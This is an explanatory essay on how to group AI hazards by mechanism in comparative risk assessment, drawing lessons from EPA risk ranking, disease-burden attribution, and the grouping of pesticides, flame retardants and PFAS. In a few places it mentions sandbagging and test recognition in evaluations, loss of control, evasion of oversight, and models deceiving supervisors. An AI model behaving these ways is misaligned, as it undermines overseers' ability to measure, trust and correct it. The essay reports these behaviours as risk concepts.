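# Decomposing AI hazards by mechanism in comparative risk assessment

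## What is being compared when AI risks are compared?

Comparative risk assessment compares several risks on common measures, such as deaths or money lost per year, to rank them or choose between them. A health ministry does this when it weighs influenza against heatwaves, and a city does it when it chooses between flood walls and fire engines. Artificial intelligence is a recent addition to such comparisons. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) quote the statement and a common complaint that AI systems already cause more mundane harms through discrimination, loss of privacy and environmental costs.

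People use the term "AI risk" for both extinction and biased courtroom software, though little that is true of one applies to the other. This raises the question of whether a risk comparison should list AI as one entry or as several, with one for each way the harm comes about. People disagree about this partly because they use a few words loosely.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

A hazard is a condition or capability that can lead to harm. A risk combines the possible harms from a hazard with their likelihood and size. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, complains that writers on AI often swap the two words. In Khlaaf's example, a language model that produces text biased against some groups is a hazard. To turn it into an entry in a risk assessment, the assessor adds a severity ("critical", for harm that may injure several people)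 and a likelihood (between one in a thousand and one in ten). Khlaaf chose these values to illustrate the format and did not measure them.

Researchers who study natural disasters split risk further. *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations reference page on PreventionWeb, attributes disaster risk to a hazard combined with the exposure and vulnerability of people and places. Exposure means the people, buildings and other assets within the hazard's reach. Vulnerability means the characteristics that make them more susceptible to its effects.

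Take a volcano. An eruption on an uninhabited island harms nobody. The same eruption above a town could kill thousands, and above a second town of the same size, with shelters and a rehearsed evacuation plan, it might kill very few. The hazard is identical in all three places and the risk is not. Zanotti and colleagues use volcanoes to make a practical point as well: nobody can stop an eruption, but authorities can refuse building permits near the crater, which cuts exposure, or stock food and water, which cuts vulnerability. (Disaster researchers often count the frequency and strength of eruptions as part of the hazard. Keeping likelihood out of the word, as Khlaaf does, makes it easier to notice when someone has shown only that a harm is possible.)

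The same split works for AI. In software that detects skin cancer, the hazard contributes most to the risk, because a missed tumour can kill the patient. A recommender system, which picks the videos or products people see online, does much less harm to any one user, but nearly everyone on a large platform is exposed to it. With social robots in elder care or in classrooms for autistic children, the concern is how susceptible the users are, since the robots reach few people and mostly make social mistakes. Zanotti and colleagues only sketch these cases and give no estimates. They also call large language models "multi-hazard systems", because one model can give a wrong diagnosis, write malicious software and generate disinformation.

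The analogy with volcanoes is limited because an eruption does not depend on people's defences, whereas a criminal with an AI system looks for the least defended target. Defenders respond by changing their defences, so hazard and vulnerability shift together. In computer security, "vulnerability" also means a flaw in a system that an attacker can exploit. A hospital may be vulnerable in the disaster researcher's sense because it has no paper records to fall back on, and in the security engineer's sense because its server runs old software.

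### What an AI system can do, tends to do and is in a position to do

A capability is what an AI system can do when someone uses or prompts it well, such as finding an exploitable flaw in a web server's code. A propensity is what the system tends to do when it has the choice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of the tendency to "hallucinate", where a model invents an answer when it could admit that it does not know. An affordance is what the system's surroundings let it do. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, published by AI Frontiers, gives the example of access to tools. A model has few affordances if it can only return text to a chat window, but many if it can also use a web browser and a company's payment system.

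Capabilities, propensities and affordances require different tests. To find a capability, the tester pushes the system to its best performance with good prompts, extra training and plenty of computing time. To find a propensity, the tester observes what the system does without pushing it toward or away from a particular behavior. The tester finds affordances mostly by inspecting how the system is set up.

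All of them appear as sources of risk in the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can sign as a way of meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its list of affordances "and other" sources includes tool access and the level of human oversight. It also includes the number of end-users, which a disaster researcher would classify as exposure, and the fragility of the social or natural environment that the model might affect, which is vulnerability.

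None of these properties is itself a harm. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks in themselves, because harm also depends on what people do with the system and how well their targets can resist. The mechanism is the causal process that leads from hazard to harm. Jackson and colleagues distinguish several mechanisms in cyberattacks: AI can make a step of an attack more likely to succeed, let an attacker run more attacks in the same time, enable people who previously lacked the skill to carry out attacks, or help coordinate an attack's stages.

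A pathway is one specific sequence of events through which a mechanism produces harm. Suppose a man with no technical training has a model write a convincing email to a clinic's receptionist, obtains her password, encrypts the patient records and demands money. That is one pathway for the mechanism of bringing in unskilled attackers. A teenager who uses a model to break into a school's unpatched server follows another. A safeguard against one pathway may do nothing about another. For example, training receptionists to spot fake emails would not stop the teenager from breaking into the school's server.

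### Three comparisons and the decisions they serve

The Center for AI Safety's statement compares AI with other hazards. That comparison is useful to anyone who divides money and attention between causes, such as a finance ministry or a large foundation. It requires a measure that makes sense for every entry and entries that do not overlap, which is hard to ensure. If someone uses an AI system to help engineer a virus, the deaths belong under both "AI" and "pandemics", and can be counted twice if the table isn't built carefully.

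Comparing one AI system with another helps people decide whether to release a system, how much testing it needs first, or which of two products to buy. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* allows a developer to treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model if the developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to materialise, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible or immaterial differences), and the developer knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. A model that qualifies is exempt from some requirements, including testing by independent outsiders.

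Developers apply the procedure separately to each risk, so a model can count as similarly safe for chemical and biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. A model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as the reference if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, even if the developer never put it through the Code's full assessment. Finding that a new model is similarly safe is therefore only as reassuring as what people know about the older one.

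The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines a related idea, marginal risk, as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A model's marginal risk can be tiny even when the existing risk is high. A series of releases, each slightly riskier than the last, can also add up to a large increase that no single comparison shows.

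Within AI, one can compare risks by mechanism, for example by weighing help for attackers against systems that escape their operators' control. Developers need this comparison to decide which safeguards to build and which tests to fund. Bengio and colleagues say that choosing between the diverse risks of general-purpose AI is a key challenge for policymakers too.

People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. If a developer shows that a new model is no more dangerous than its predecessor, a newspaper cannot infer that fears about AI are overblown. Likewise, a laboratory cannot justify work on its own favourite mechanism by citing a funder's conclusion that AI deserves as much money as pandemic preparedness. The decisions also need different evidence. Jackson and colleagues point out that someone who sets a limit on tolerable risk may need cautious, upper-bound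 estimates, whereas someone who ranks safeguards may manage with rough ones. Two analysts can disagree widely about the yearly damage and still agree on which safeguard to fund first.

### One answer or several

An aggregate assessment gives a single judgement or number for all the risk from AI, or from one AI system. A decomposed assessment gives one for each mechanism. The same systems may rank differently from one mechanism to another, and different mechanisms may need different safeguards.

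Suppose one AI system is a weak language model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. Another is a strong AI agent, which pursues goals using tools and with little human supervision. A company runs the agent on its own servers, and customers give it broad permissions over their email, files and bank payments.

If the mechanism is misuse by large numbers of people with modest skills, the weak model may well be worse than the agent. Users can train away the weak model's refusals and run it on their own computers, where nobody sees what they do with it, and the developer cannot take the copies back. The agent's operator can refuse requests, keep logs and close accounts. If the mechanism is a system taking damaging actions that nobody asked for, the weak model can do very little in a chat window. The agent could delete a firm's records or send its money to the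 wrong place, and whether it does so depends heavily on its propensities.

The two systems also need different safeguards. For the downloadable model, the developer has to act before release, by keeping dangerous material out of the training data or by not publishing the weights. After release, society has to rely mostly on its own defences. For the agent, the operator can narrow its permissions, require human approval for irreversible steps and shut it down. The operator's controls don't work on copies of the model that other people have downloaded. The overall verdict that the agent is more dangerous could therefore be correct and still be a poor guide to what to do about the model.

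The order does not necessarily reverse, though. If users can get nothing from the weak model that they couldn't find with a search engine, its uplift, the risk it adds beyond what would exist without it, is close to zero, however many copies are in circulation. Whether decomposition changes the decision depends on the particular systems.

There is a case for assessing AI risk as a whole, because a person who must split a budget between AI and pandemics needs an overall view of each, and a list of separate mechanisms omits whatever nobody thought to include. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper worried that many current methods cover only selected scenarios and may therefore give lower bounds on the total risk. Khlaaf, however, argues that a general-purpose model without defined operating conditions has so many applications that assessing its overall risk becomes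 intractable. The workshop's 22 experts also leaned towards several risk models instead of a unified one, partly because determining whether a system has crossed a danger threshold is a different modelling problem from determining which safeguard works best. Their preference supports decomposition by mechanism only indirectly, since one could build several models of the same mechanism.

### What "unmeasured" can mean

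Aggregate and decomposed assessments both depend on properties that nobody has measured, sometimes because nobody has run a test. Such gaps are common with general-purpose systems because users put them to work in settings the developer did not foresee. If a developer tests an agent only on programming tasks and a customer connects it to a payroll system, nobody knows how it will behave there. Someone with access, time and money could test it and find out.

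In other cases a test exists but is a poor proxy for the property of interest. According to Jackson and colleagues, benchmark results are most useful as signs that a capability exists, and provide little information about how likely or how consequential its use would be. Bengio and colleagues call the mismatch between benchmark results and real-world usefulness or risk an "evaluation gap". They also report that models more commonly distinguish tests from real use than before, and they describe "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its capabilities in an evaluation. A good result on a test of propensity may then mean that the model behaves well, or that it recognised the test. A poor proxy is easier to overlook than a missing test because the assessment still contains a number. Someone has to design a better test, since repeating the same one will not fix the problem.

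Some properties cannot be tested at present. Zanotti and colleagues count many AI systems among what the philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls experimental technologies, whose risks and benefits are hard to estimate before real-world use. Some effects may appear only when a whole society uses a system. Zanotti and colleagues suggest starting with few users and monitoring closely, but they concede that larger trials reveal more about mass use while putting more people at risk. How to assign a value in the meantime is a separate problem with its own methods.

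An insurer can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues note that no such record exists for the catastrophic AI events that risk models try to anticipate, because these events have not happened. They add that measurement can also become harder with time. Estimating how much AI adds to cyberattacks requires knowing what attackers achieve without it, and examples of unaided attacks grow scarce as AI becomes a routine part of attackers' work. Researchers may then have to give AI to some volunteers, withhold it from others, and compare the results.

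## How have other fields decided what to assess as one risk?

Environmental regulators faced this question in 1986, when Lee Thomas, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked about 75 of its scientists and managers to compare the problems the agency might work on. They divided these problems into 31 areas, such as indoor radon, pesticide residues on food and abandoned hazardous waste sites, and reported their comparison in *Unfinished Business* (1987).

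Four work groups spent about nine months on the comparison. Each took one kind of harm: cancer, other damage to health, damage to ecosystems, or "welfare" effects such as damaged materials and poor visibility. In *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*, Morgenstern (1987), the director of the agency's policy analysis office, described the method as a systematic way of generating informed judgements. Participants collected existing studies, found less in them than they had hoped, and filled the gaps with their own opinions.

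No problem ranked high on all four kinds of harm or low on all four. Indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, ranked high for health and low for ecosystems and welfare. Global warming ranked low for health and high for the other two. The groups did not try to combine the four rankings, because that would have required deciding how to weigh, for example, cancer cases against fish deaths.

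The rankings did not closely match the agency's spending. The agency put a lot of effort into hazardous waste sites and leaking underground tanks, which posed medium or low risks, and little into indoor radon. Morgenstern noticed that its priorities followed public opinion more closely than they followed the experts' estimates. He was careful about what to infer from this, since the groups had estimated the risk that remained with existing controls in place. A problem could therefore rank low because the agency was already spending heavily on it. The groups had also left out the cost of reducing each risk.

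### Categories that follow an organisation chart

Morgenstern explains that the agency chose areas corresponding roughly to its existing programmes and laws because it wanted units that matched its decisions about programmes. It could instead have divided the same problems by pollutant, source, route of exposure, or medium (air, water and so on). In practice, something counted as one risk if one programme dealt with it. This rule made sense for an agency that divides its money among programmes, but it affected the results.

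For outdoor air, the EPA has one programme for "criteria air pollutants", a group of common pollutants that includes lead, ozone, carbon monoxide and airborne particles, and another for hazardous air pollutants. Some airborne particles and some volatile organic compounds (carbon-based chemicals that evaporate easily) cause cancer. The agency controlled both under its rules for criteria pollutants, but the cancer work group counted the cancers they cause under hazardous air pollutants. In the cancer ranking, hazardous air pollutants came sixth and criteria pollutants 22nd. A different definition would not have changed anyone's exposure, but the group acknowledged that it would have made criteria pollutants "rise considerably in the ranking".

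The group found no cancer risk in the category "other air pollutants" because it had already assigned every outdoor carcinogen to a different category.

Drinking water posed a similar problem. If chemicals leak from an abandoned dump into a well, the resulting cancers could be counted under waste sites or under drinking water. The work group put just over 1,000 cancers a year under abandoned sites and 400 to 1,000 under drinking water, and ranked the sites higher. It added that the risk from drinking water would have been higher if that category had included every source of groundwater contamination. The two estimates also used different methods, so the category boundaries don't explain the whole difference. The drinking water figure was based on contaminants that inspectors had detected in public supplies, while the figure for abandoned sites was extrapolated from 35 sites to about 25,000.

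A category's breadth also affected its rank. Workers' exposure to chemicals tied with indoor radon for first place, although the estimates were about 250 cancers a year for the workers and 5,000 to 20,000 for radon. The group had data on only four of the more than 20,000 chemicals that workers might encounter, so it ranked the category largely on risks nobody had measured. Morgenstern describes the same difficulty with hazardous air pollutants, where reasonably good data existed for about 30 chemicals out of hundreds or thousands. Those 30 might account for only a small part of the risk, or they might be the most harmful ones if the agency had studied the most worrying chemicals first.

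Some boundaries matter less. The work group estimated about 40 cancers a year from municipal waste sites, about 40 from contaminated sludge, and 10 to 20 from mining waste. Merging the three would give about 100, far below the 6,000 it estimated for pesticide residues on food. All of these estimates are incomplete, and the waste categories overlap. Redrawing a boundary changes a ranking most when it moves a large source of harm from one category to another, as with carcinogenic particles in the air.

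States, cities and the EPA's regional offices then ran similar projects. Konisky (2001), in *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis*, counted more than forty and found that no two used the same list. Some differences reflected local problems, such as Arizona's entry for valley fever, a fungal disease. Projects also defined entries differently. For example, Vermont and Clinton County, Ohio, each had one entry for outdoor air pollution, while the EPA had three. Konisky thinks any approach can be useful if the participants understand the definitions, but warns that comparing results between projects requires merging or splitting entries first.

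### Choosing categories on purpose

In *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking*, Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000) at Carnegie Mellon University argue that any practical ranking has to group hazards into a manageable number of categories. They also argue that defining the categories requires value choices, which can have important effects on the ranking.

In the EPA's list, for example, the cancer work group considered asbestos under both workers' exposure to chemicals and consumers' exposure. Readers of the ranking can therefore compare workplaces with consumer products, but not asbestos with benzene, which they would need to do if they were deciding which substances to ban. A trade union would probably prefer the EPA's version, since it makes the danger to workers visible. Whether to group risks by substance or by who is exposed depends on what the ranking's users need to compare, so more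 data on asbestos would not settle the choice.

The usual ways to group risks correspond to different points on the path from source to victim. Suppose a child breathes in soot from a diesel engine. An assessor using the groupings Konisky describes could classify this by pollutant (particulate matter), source (motor vehicles), route (air) or receptor (people). All four classifications are accurate, but they suggest different people to put in charge.

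Morgan, Florig and colleagues advise most organisations to start by grouping risks by environmental loading or initiating event. A loading is something released into the environment, such as soot or a pesticide. An initiating event, such as an earthquake or explosion, starts a chain of harm. Both come fairly early in the chain, which leaves room to intervene afterwards. Morgan and colleagues expect organisations to modify the resulting categories in light of other considerations, and recommend looking at several schemes and borrowing from each.

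The National Research Council's *A Risk-Characterization Framework for Decision-Making at the Food and Drug Administration* (2011), written by a committee advising the US regulator of food and medicines, applies existing criteria for good risk categories. Categories should be exhaustive, so that no relevant risk is missing; mutually exclusive, so that nobody counts a risk twice; and homogeneous enough that people can evaluate every category on the same attributes. They should also suit the organisation's structure and legal duties, and be few enough to rank, generally 15 to 30.

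Satisfying all of these at once is hard. A limit of 30 categories pushes the organisation towards broad ones, which are rarely homogeneous. Categories that match the organisation's structure may not be mutually exclusive, since two offices may have good reasons to work on the same leaking dump. The FDA offered the committee a list of 28 product categories that mostly mirrored its five product centres. The committee objected that some categories were much more specific than others, and suggested that medical devices might be better grouped by their three existing risk classes.

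AI developers and governments are also tempted to list risks according to how they divide their staff. If a company has one team for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons, its list of AI risks will probably have an entry for each, and a harm that neither team handles may be left out. Both entries may be reasonable, but having a team for each is poor evidence that the list is complete.

Ranking the same hazards several times, with different categories each time, would show how much the choice of categories affects the ranking. Morgan, Florig and colleagues liked this idea in principle, but they doubted that agencies would have the resources or patience for it and suggested that other groups in society might do it instead.

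### Agreement once the list is fixed

Researchers have tested whether people rank a given list of risks consistently. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, complained that earlier projects had used widely varying categories and attributes, and that nobody had assessed whether their rankings were valid or reproducible. In their method, experts define the categories, choose the attributes that matter, such as the number of deaths, and describe each risk on a standardised summary sheet. Groups of lay people or officials then use the sheets to rank the risks. To test the method, the researchers invented a middle school whose pupils faced 22 health and safety risks.

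In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) asked 218 risk managers to rank the invented school's risks, individually and in groups, using two procedures. In the holistic procedure, participants ordered the risks by overall judgement. In the multiattribute procedure, they judged how important each attribute was, and the researchers derived an order from those weights. The two orders will differ if someone cares most about deaths but ranks a rarely fatal risk first.

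The two procedures produced reasonably consistent rankings for both individuals and groups, which the researchers took as a sign that people have an underlying notion of riskiness that both procedures measure. Different individuals and groups also produced similar rankings, even where they disagreed about the importance of the attributes. For example, if the risk that kills the most pupils also injures the most, people who care about deaths and people who care about injuries will both rank it first. Consistency and agreement were lower for a set of high-variance risks. Participants reported high satisfaction with the process and the results.

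The method has also worked outside the invented school. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* describes a trial with Chinese participants. Their rankings were again consistent between procedures, and their agreement increased during the exercise. Cultural differences had no substantial effect on the measures of validity. Russell Lundberg, in a 2013 dissertation published by RAND, an American research institute, applied the method to ten threats to homeland security. His participants ranked pandemic influenza first, followed by hurricanes, earthquakes and tornadoes. They agreed least about terrorist nuclear detonations and accidents with toxic industrial chemicals, whose likelihood is uncertain and whose consequences could be enormous. Lundberg warns that his volunteers did not represent the American public.

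All of these participants ranked a list that someone else had drawn up, so their agreement is evidence about the ranking procedure, not the categories. Lundberg's list, for instance, has separate entries for nuclear detonations (fifth), explosive bombings (sixth) and anthrax attacks (ninth). We can't tell from the ranking whether a single "terrorism" entry combining all three would have placed above hurricanes, because a ranking doesn't record how far apart the entries are.

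A ranking alone also hides where people disagreed. In their progress report to the EPA, *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck (2000) argue that decision makers also need a "thick description" that covers the sources of agreement and disagreement and the risks likely to cause trouble. They tried a draft on three volunteers, too few to show that it helps.

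### When one death has several causes

Environmental agencies mostly tried to avoid double counting by assigning each harm to one category. The cancer work group declined to rank estuaries and wetlands because the harm there came largely from contaminated seafood that it had counted under other entries. Epidemiologists often count the same harm in more than one category and keep track of the overlap.

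The Global Burden of Disease studies, which estimate what kills and disables people around the world, have separate lists for causes of death, such as stroke or lung cancer, and risk factors, such as smoking, air pollution and high blood pressure. The researchers assign every death to one underlying cause, so the deaths from all causes add up to the total. A death can be counted under several risk factors, so their shares can add up to more than 100%.

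To attribute deaths to a risk factor, the researchers compare the actual world with a counterfactual world in which exposure to that factor is at the level that minimises risk. For smoking, this means that nobody has ever smoked. For blood pressure, it means that everyone has a low but healthy pressure, since nobody can live with a pressure of zero. The attributable share is the proportion of deaths that would not have occurred in the counterfactual world, with everything else unchanged.

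A hypothetical town of 6,000 people shows why the shares overlap. Half the people smoke, a third live with polluted air, and smoking is equally common in polluted and unpolluted areas. Each factor alone triples the risk of dying this year, and both together multiply it by nine.

| Exposure | People | Risk of dying this year | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
| Smoking only | 2,000 | 3% | 60 |
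| Polluted air only | 1,000 | 3% | 30 |
| Both | 1,000 | 9% | 90 |

That makes 200 deaths. If nobody had smoked, there would have been 100, so smoking is responsible for 50%. If the air had been clean, there would have been 120, so pollution is responsible for 40%. If nobody had smoked and the air had been clean, all 6,000 people would have faced the 1% risk and 60 would have died. Smoking and pollution are therefore jointly responsible for 140 of the 200 deaths, or 70%, which is less than the 90% obtained by adding their separate shares.

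The missing 20% is 40 deaths among people exposed to both factors. Either change alone would have prevented these deaths, so they count in full towards smoking and in full towards pollution. When the factors are independent and their effects multiply, as they do here, the shortcut is to multiply the shares of deaths that would remain. Half of the deaths remain without smoking, and 60% of those remain once the air is clean:

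1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7

Treating two risk factors as independent gives the wrong combined effect if they tend to occur together, as when smokers cluster in a polluted area, or if one works partly through the other. A salty diet, for example, kills partly by raising blood pressure, so an analyst who assumes diet and blood pressure are independent will overstate their combined effect.

Epidemiologists do not need risk factors to be mutually exclusive. They treat something as one risk factor if they can describe a world in which it alone is different. Similarly, when an AI-assisted virus kills people, the disease is the cause of death and the AI system is more like a risk factor. The deaths can therefore appear under both "pandemics" and "AI", provided that nobody adds the two lists together. Someone still has to estimate how much the AI system helped the attackers, which depends on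 what they would have used instead. Adding up deaths across several AI mechanisms could also count some deaths more than once.

Attributable shares, like the EPA's ranking, measure the size of a problem, not how easily it can be reduced. Smoking causes half the deaths in the invented town, but a tobacco tax would prevent only some of those deaths.

### Pesticides that poison in the same way

Chemical regulators choose explicitly between grouping chemicals by class and grouping them by mechanism, because assessing chemicals separately can hide a danger. Suppose a meal contains residues of ten pesticides, each at a fifth of its safe dose. A regulator who checks them one at a time will approve them all. But if they all damage the body in the same way and their doses add up, anyone who eats the meal gets the equivalent of twice the safe dose.

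The US Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires the EPA to consider the combined effects of substances that share a "common mechanism of toxicity" when it sets limits for pesticide residues in food. Under the agency's guidance, substances share a mechanism if they cause the same toxic effect through essentially the same sequence of major biochemical events, and it is not enough that they are used on the same crops or belong to the same chemical family.

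Organophosphate insecticides are the standard example. Nerve cells signal to muscles with a chemical messenger called acetylcholine, and an enzyme then breaks the messenger down so that the signal stops. Organophosphates disable the enzyme, so the signal continues, and at high doses the victim can stop breathing. Because they all do this, the EPA could treat them as more or less concentrated versions of one poison. It chose a reference chemical and expressed the potency of the others relative to it. If a pesticide is a tenth as potent as the reference, ten micrograms of it count as one microgram of the reference. The assessor can then add up the converted amounts of all the organophosphates in a meal.

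Grouping chemicals by mechanism still requires a judgment about how similar their mechanisms must be. Organophosphates and N-methyl carbamates are two families of insecticides that disable the same enzyme. The effect of the carbamates usually wears off within hours, while the enzyme recovers from organophosphates much more slowly. The EPA assessed the two families separately. They share a mechanism if it is defined as disabling the enzyme, but not if the definition also includes recovery time.

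The same problem will arise with AI, where "helps an attacker" could be one mechanism or several, depending on the level of detail. Assessors can use the pesticide rule to choose that level. A description is detailed enough if they can convert doses of one member of the group into doses of another and add them without a large error.

*Unfinished Business* also grouped pesticides differently from the common-mechanism rule. Its single entry for "pesticide residues on food" covered herbicides, fungicides, insecticides and a growth regulator. The rule would split that entry up because these chemicals harm people in different ways. It would also group organophosphates on food with those from drinking water and household use, which the 1987 list placed elsewhere. Neither grouping is a mistake, since the EPA's managers wanted to know how large the food problem was, while a toxicologist setting a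 limit needs to know which doses to add.

### Flame retardants and the limits of a chemical family

Organohalogen flame retardants are carbon-based chemicals containing bromine or chlorine that manufacturers add to furniture foam, electronics casings and other products. In 2015 a coalition of health, consumer and firefighters' groups petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban several kinds of household product containing any of these chemicals in a form that could escape from the product. The coalition asked about the whole family because when regulators restrict one flame retardant, manufacturers can switch to a related one that nobody has tested, and regulators then have to start again.

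The commission asked the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, how to assess the hazards of the family as a whole. In *A Class Approach to Hazard Assessment of Organohalogen Flame Retardants* (2019), their committee concluded that the family was too varied to assess as a single class and proposed subclasses based on chemical structure, physical and chemical properties, and predicted biological activity.

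The committee judged a subclass by whether evidence about one member supported reliable conclusions about the others. A toxicity study of one chemical is informative about a closely related chemical that dissolves, breaks down and acts in the body in a similar way, but much less so about one that only has bromine in common with it. Within a good subclass, an assessor can extend results from the tested chemicals to the untested ones, which toxicologists call read-across.

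The committee considered dividing a large family of chemicals into subclasses to be a class approach, not a return to examining chemicals one by one. In its view, the commission could assess the hazards of each subclass separately and still make one policy decision about many chemicals.

Using subclasses also has drawbacks. Each subclass needs its own evidence, and some will have little or none, or will contain chemicals whose test results conflict. An agency with few staff might spend years assessing them while the products stay on sale. The petitioners saw this delay as part of the harm. A regulator could reply that banning the whole family might remove some harmless chemicals and push manufacturers towards worse ones outside it.

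### Are PFAS one risk?

The largest current dispute about grouping concerns per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals with carbon atoms bonded to fluorine. Manufacturers have used them in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing, firefighting foam and medical devices. The carbon-fluorine bond is very strong, which makes the chemicals useful but also means that many of them, or the products they break down into, hardly degrade in the environment.

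Kwiatkowski and colleagues argue in *Scientific Basis for Managing PFAS as a Chemical Class* (2020) that PFAS should be treated together, mainly because they persist. If a substance doesn't break down, continued releases make it build up in water, soil and living things, and removing it later is extremely difficult. If researchers discover decades later that it is toxic, people will still be exposed long after factories stop making it. The best-studied PFAS have also proved harmful, and testing thousands of chemicals one at a time would take far too long.

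Supporters of the class approach can also cite what happened when regulators dealt with chemicals one at a time. Manufacturers phased out PFOA, once used to make non-stick coatings, and some replaced it with a related substance, GenX. GenX leaves the human body faster than PFOA, but it also persists in the environment and was found in drinking water in North Carolina. Later research raised concerns about its effects on the liver.

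Opponents point out that the family includes gases, liquids and solid plastics. Some PFAS stay in the blood for years while others leave within days. Fluoropolymers, the plastics used for pan coatings and some medical implants, have molecules so large that they hardly enter cells. *Grouping of PFAS for Human Health Risk Assessment* (Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reported the views of an expert panel. Most panellists thought it inappropriate to assume that all PFAS are equally toxic, and the panel generally agreed that persistence alone was not enough to justify grouping them in human health assessments.

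Supporters of managing PFAS together reply that a finished pan coating may be fairly inert, but making and disposing of it can release smaller, mobile PFAS. This is a good reason to look at a product's whole life, but it doesn't show that the coating and the smaller chemicals are equally dangerous. The argument for managing them together doesn't depend on their being equally dangerous.

Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides having different decisions in mind. A regulator setting a limit for drinking water must know how much of a particular substance is harmful. Persistence is a poor test for this, and treating a weak PFAS as if it were as potent as PFOA would give a badly wrong limit. A regulator deciding whether manufacturers should go on using a chemical in ski wax may only need to know that it persists and that skiers have alternatives.

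Some disagreement would remain even after this distinction is made. People who agree that the question is about use rather than a safe dose can still differ over whether persistence without demonstrated toxicity justifies a restriction. That depends on how likely they think an untested PFAS is to prove harmful, and on how much they mind losing useful products if it doesn't. Toxicity tests can help them estimate the likelihood of harm, but not decide how much losing those products matters.

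In 2023, authorities in five European countries proposed restricting PFAS as a group across the European Union. Their proposal includes temporary exemptions for uses where substitutes are not yet available. They thus treat PFAS as one class to justify the restriction, but divide them by use to decide how quickly it should apply.

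## By which properties can AI hazards be separated?

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) compiles 1,612 risks from 65 classifications of AI hazards. Two classifications could use the same word, such as "privacy", for different things. The average classification covered 8 of the 24 kinds of risk on the repository's final list, and none covered more than 19.

The researchers built two classifications and sorted every risk with both, because the classifications they were trying to merge did not fit into one list. Some described causes, such as people building a dangerous system by mistake, and others described narrower hazards or harms, such as noisy training data. Entries of one sort did not fit under entries of the other.

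### Domains of harm and developers' frameworks

Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice must always assess four risks, which CSET lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other serious risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the broad categories for that search as public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society.

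Sorting by domain lets experts use knowledge they already have. A virologist knows which steps in making a pathogen are difficult, and most governments have an agency that deals with outbreaks. But only some of the Code's entries are domains. "CBRN" describes what hurts people, whereas "loss of control" describes how the harm comes about, with people unable to direct a system or shut it down. It doesn't specify the kind of harm, which could be financial loss or death. An AI system that escaped its operators and attacked a power grid would belong under both loss of control and cyber offence.

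Developers' safety frameworks use a similar list. Under these frameworks, a company sets capability thresholds in advance, tests its models against them and commits to safeguards for any model that crosses one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

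OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires different safeguards for different categories of capability. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model with High biological or chemical capabilities needs tighter security and, if outsiders can use it, safeguards against misuse. Only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developer did not want. So a model that deceived its supervisors but was bad at hacking would not trigger them.

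According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Dangers that don't meet all five criteria can go into a second group, the Research Categories, which have no binding thresholds. In the 2025 version of the framework, this group included long-range autonomy and the ability to undermine safeguards.

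Companies also disagree about which domains belong on the list. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the 2025 version of its framework, a change that the blogger thezvi criticised in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation the same year. Developers who have signed the EU's Code must assess manipulation even if their own framework has no threshold for it. In a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law.

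### Sources and causes

Hazards can also be divided using the Code's distinction between capabilities, propensities and affordances. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives examples from the Code's appendix. The capabilities include offensive cyber skills and the ability to evade human oversight. The propensities include misalignment with human intent, unreliability, lawlessness and discriminatory bias.

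This division helps people decide who should fix a problem. A developer can change a propensity with further training, and an operator can remove an affordance by withdrawing a permission. The division is less useful for sorting events, because most harms depend on capability, propensity and affordance together. An agent that deletes a firm's records must be capable of deleting them, be inclined to do so and have access to them.

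The sources also overlap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that the capabilities of the most advanced systems depend on context, prompting and connected tools. If a model is bad at arithmetic and someone gives it a calculator, people can reasonably disagree about whether its capabilities have changed or only its affordances.

Slattery and colleagues sort causes by entity (a human or an AI system), intent and timing. They call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if the outcome is unexpected. Timing separates risks that occur before a system is deployed from those that occur after.

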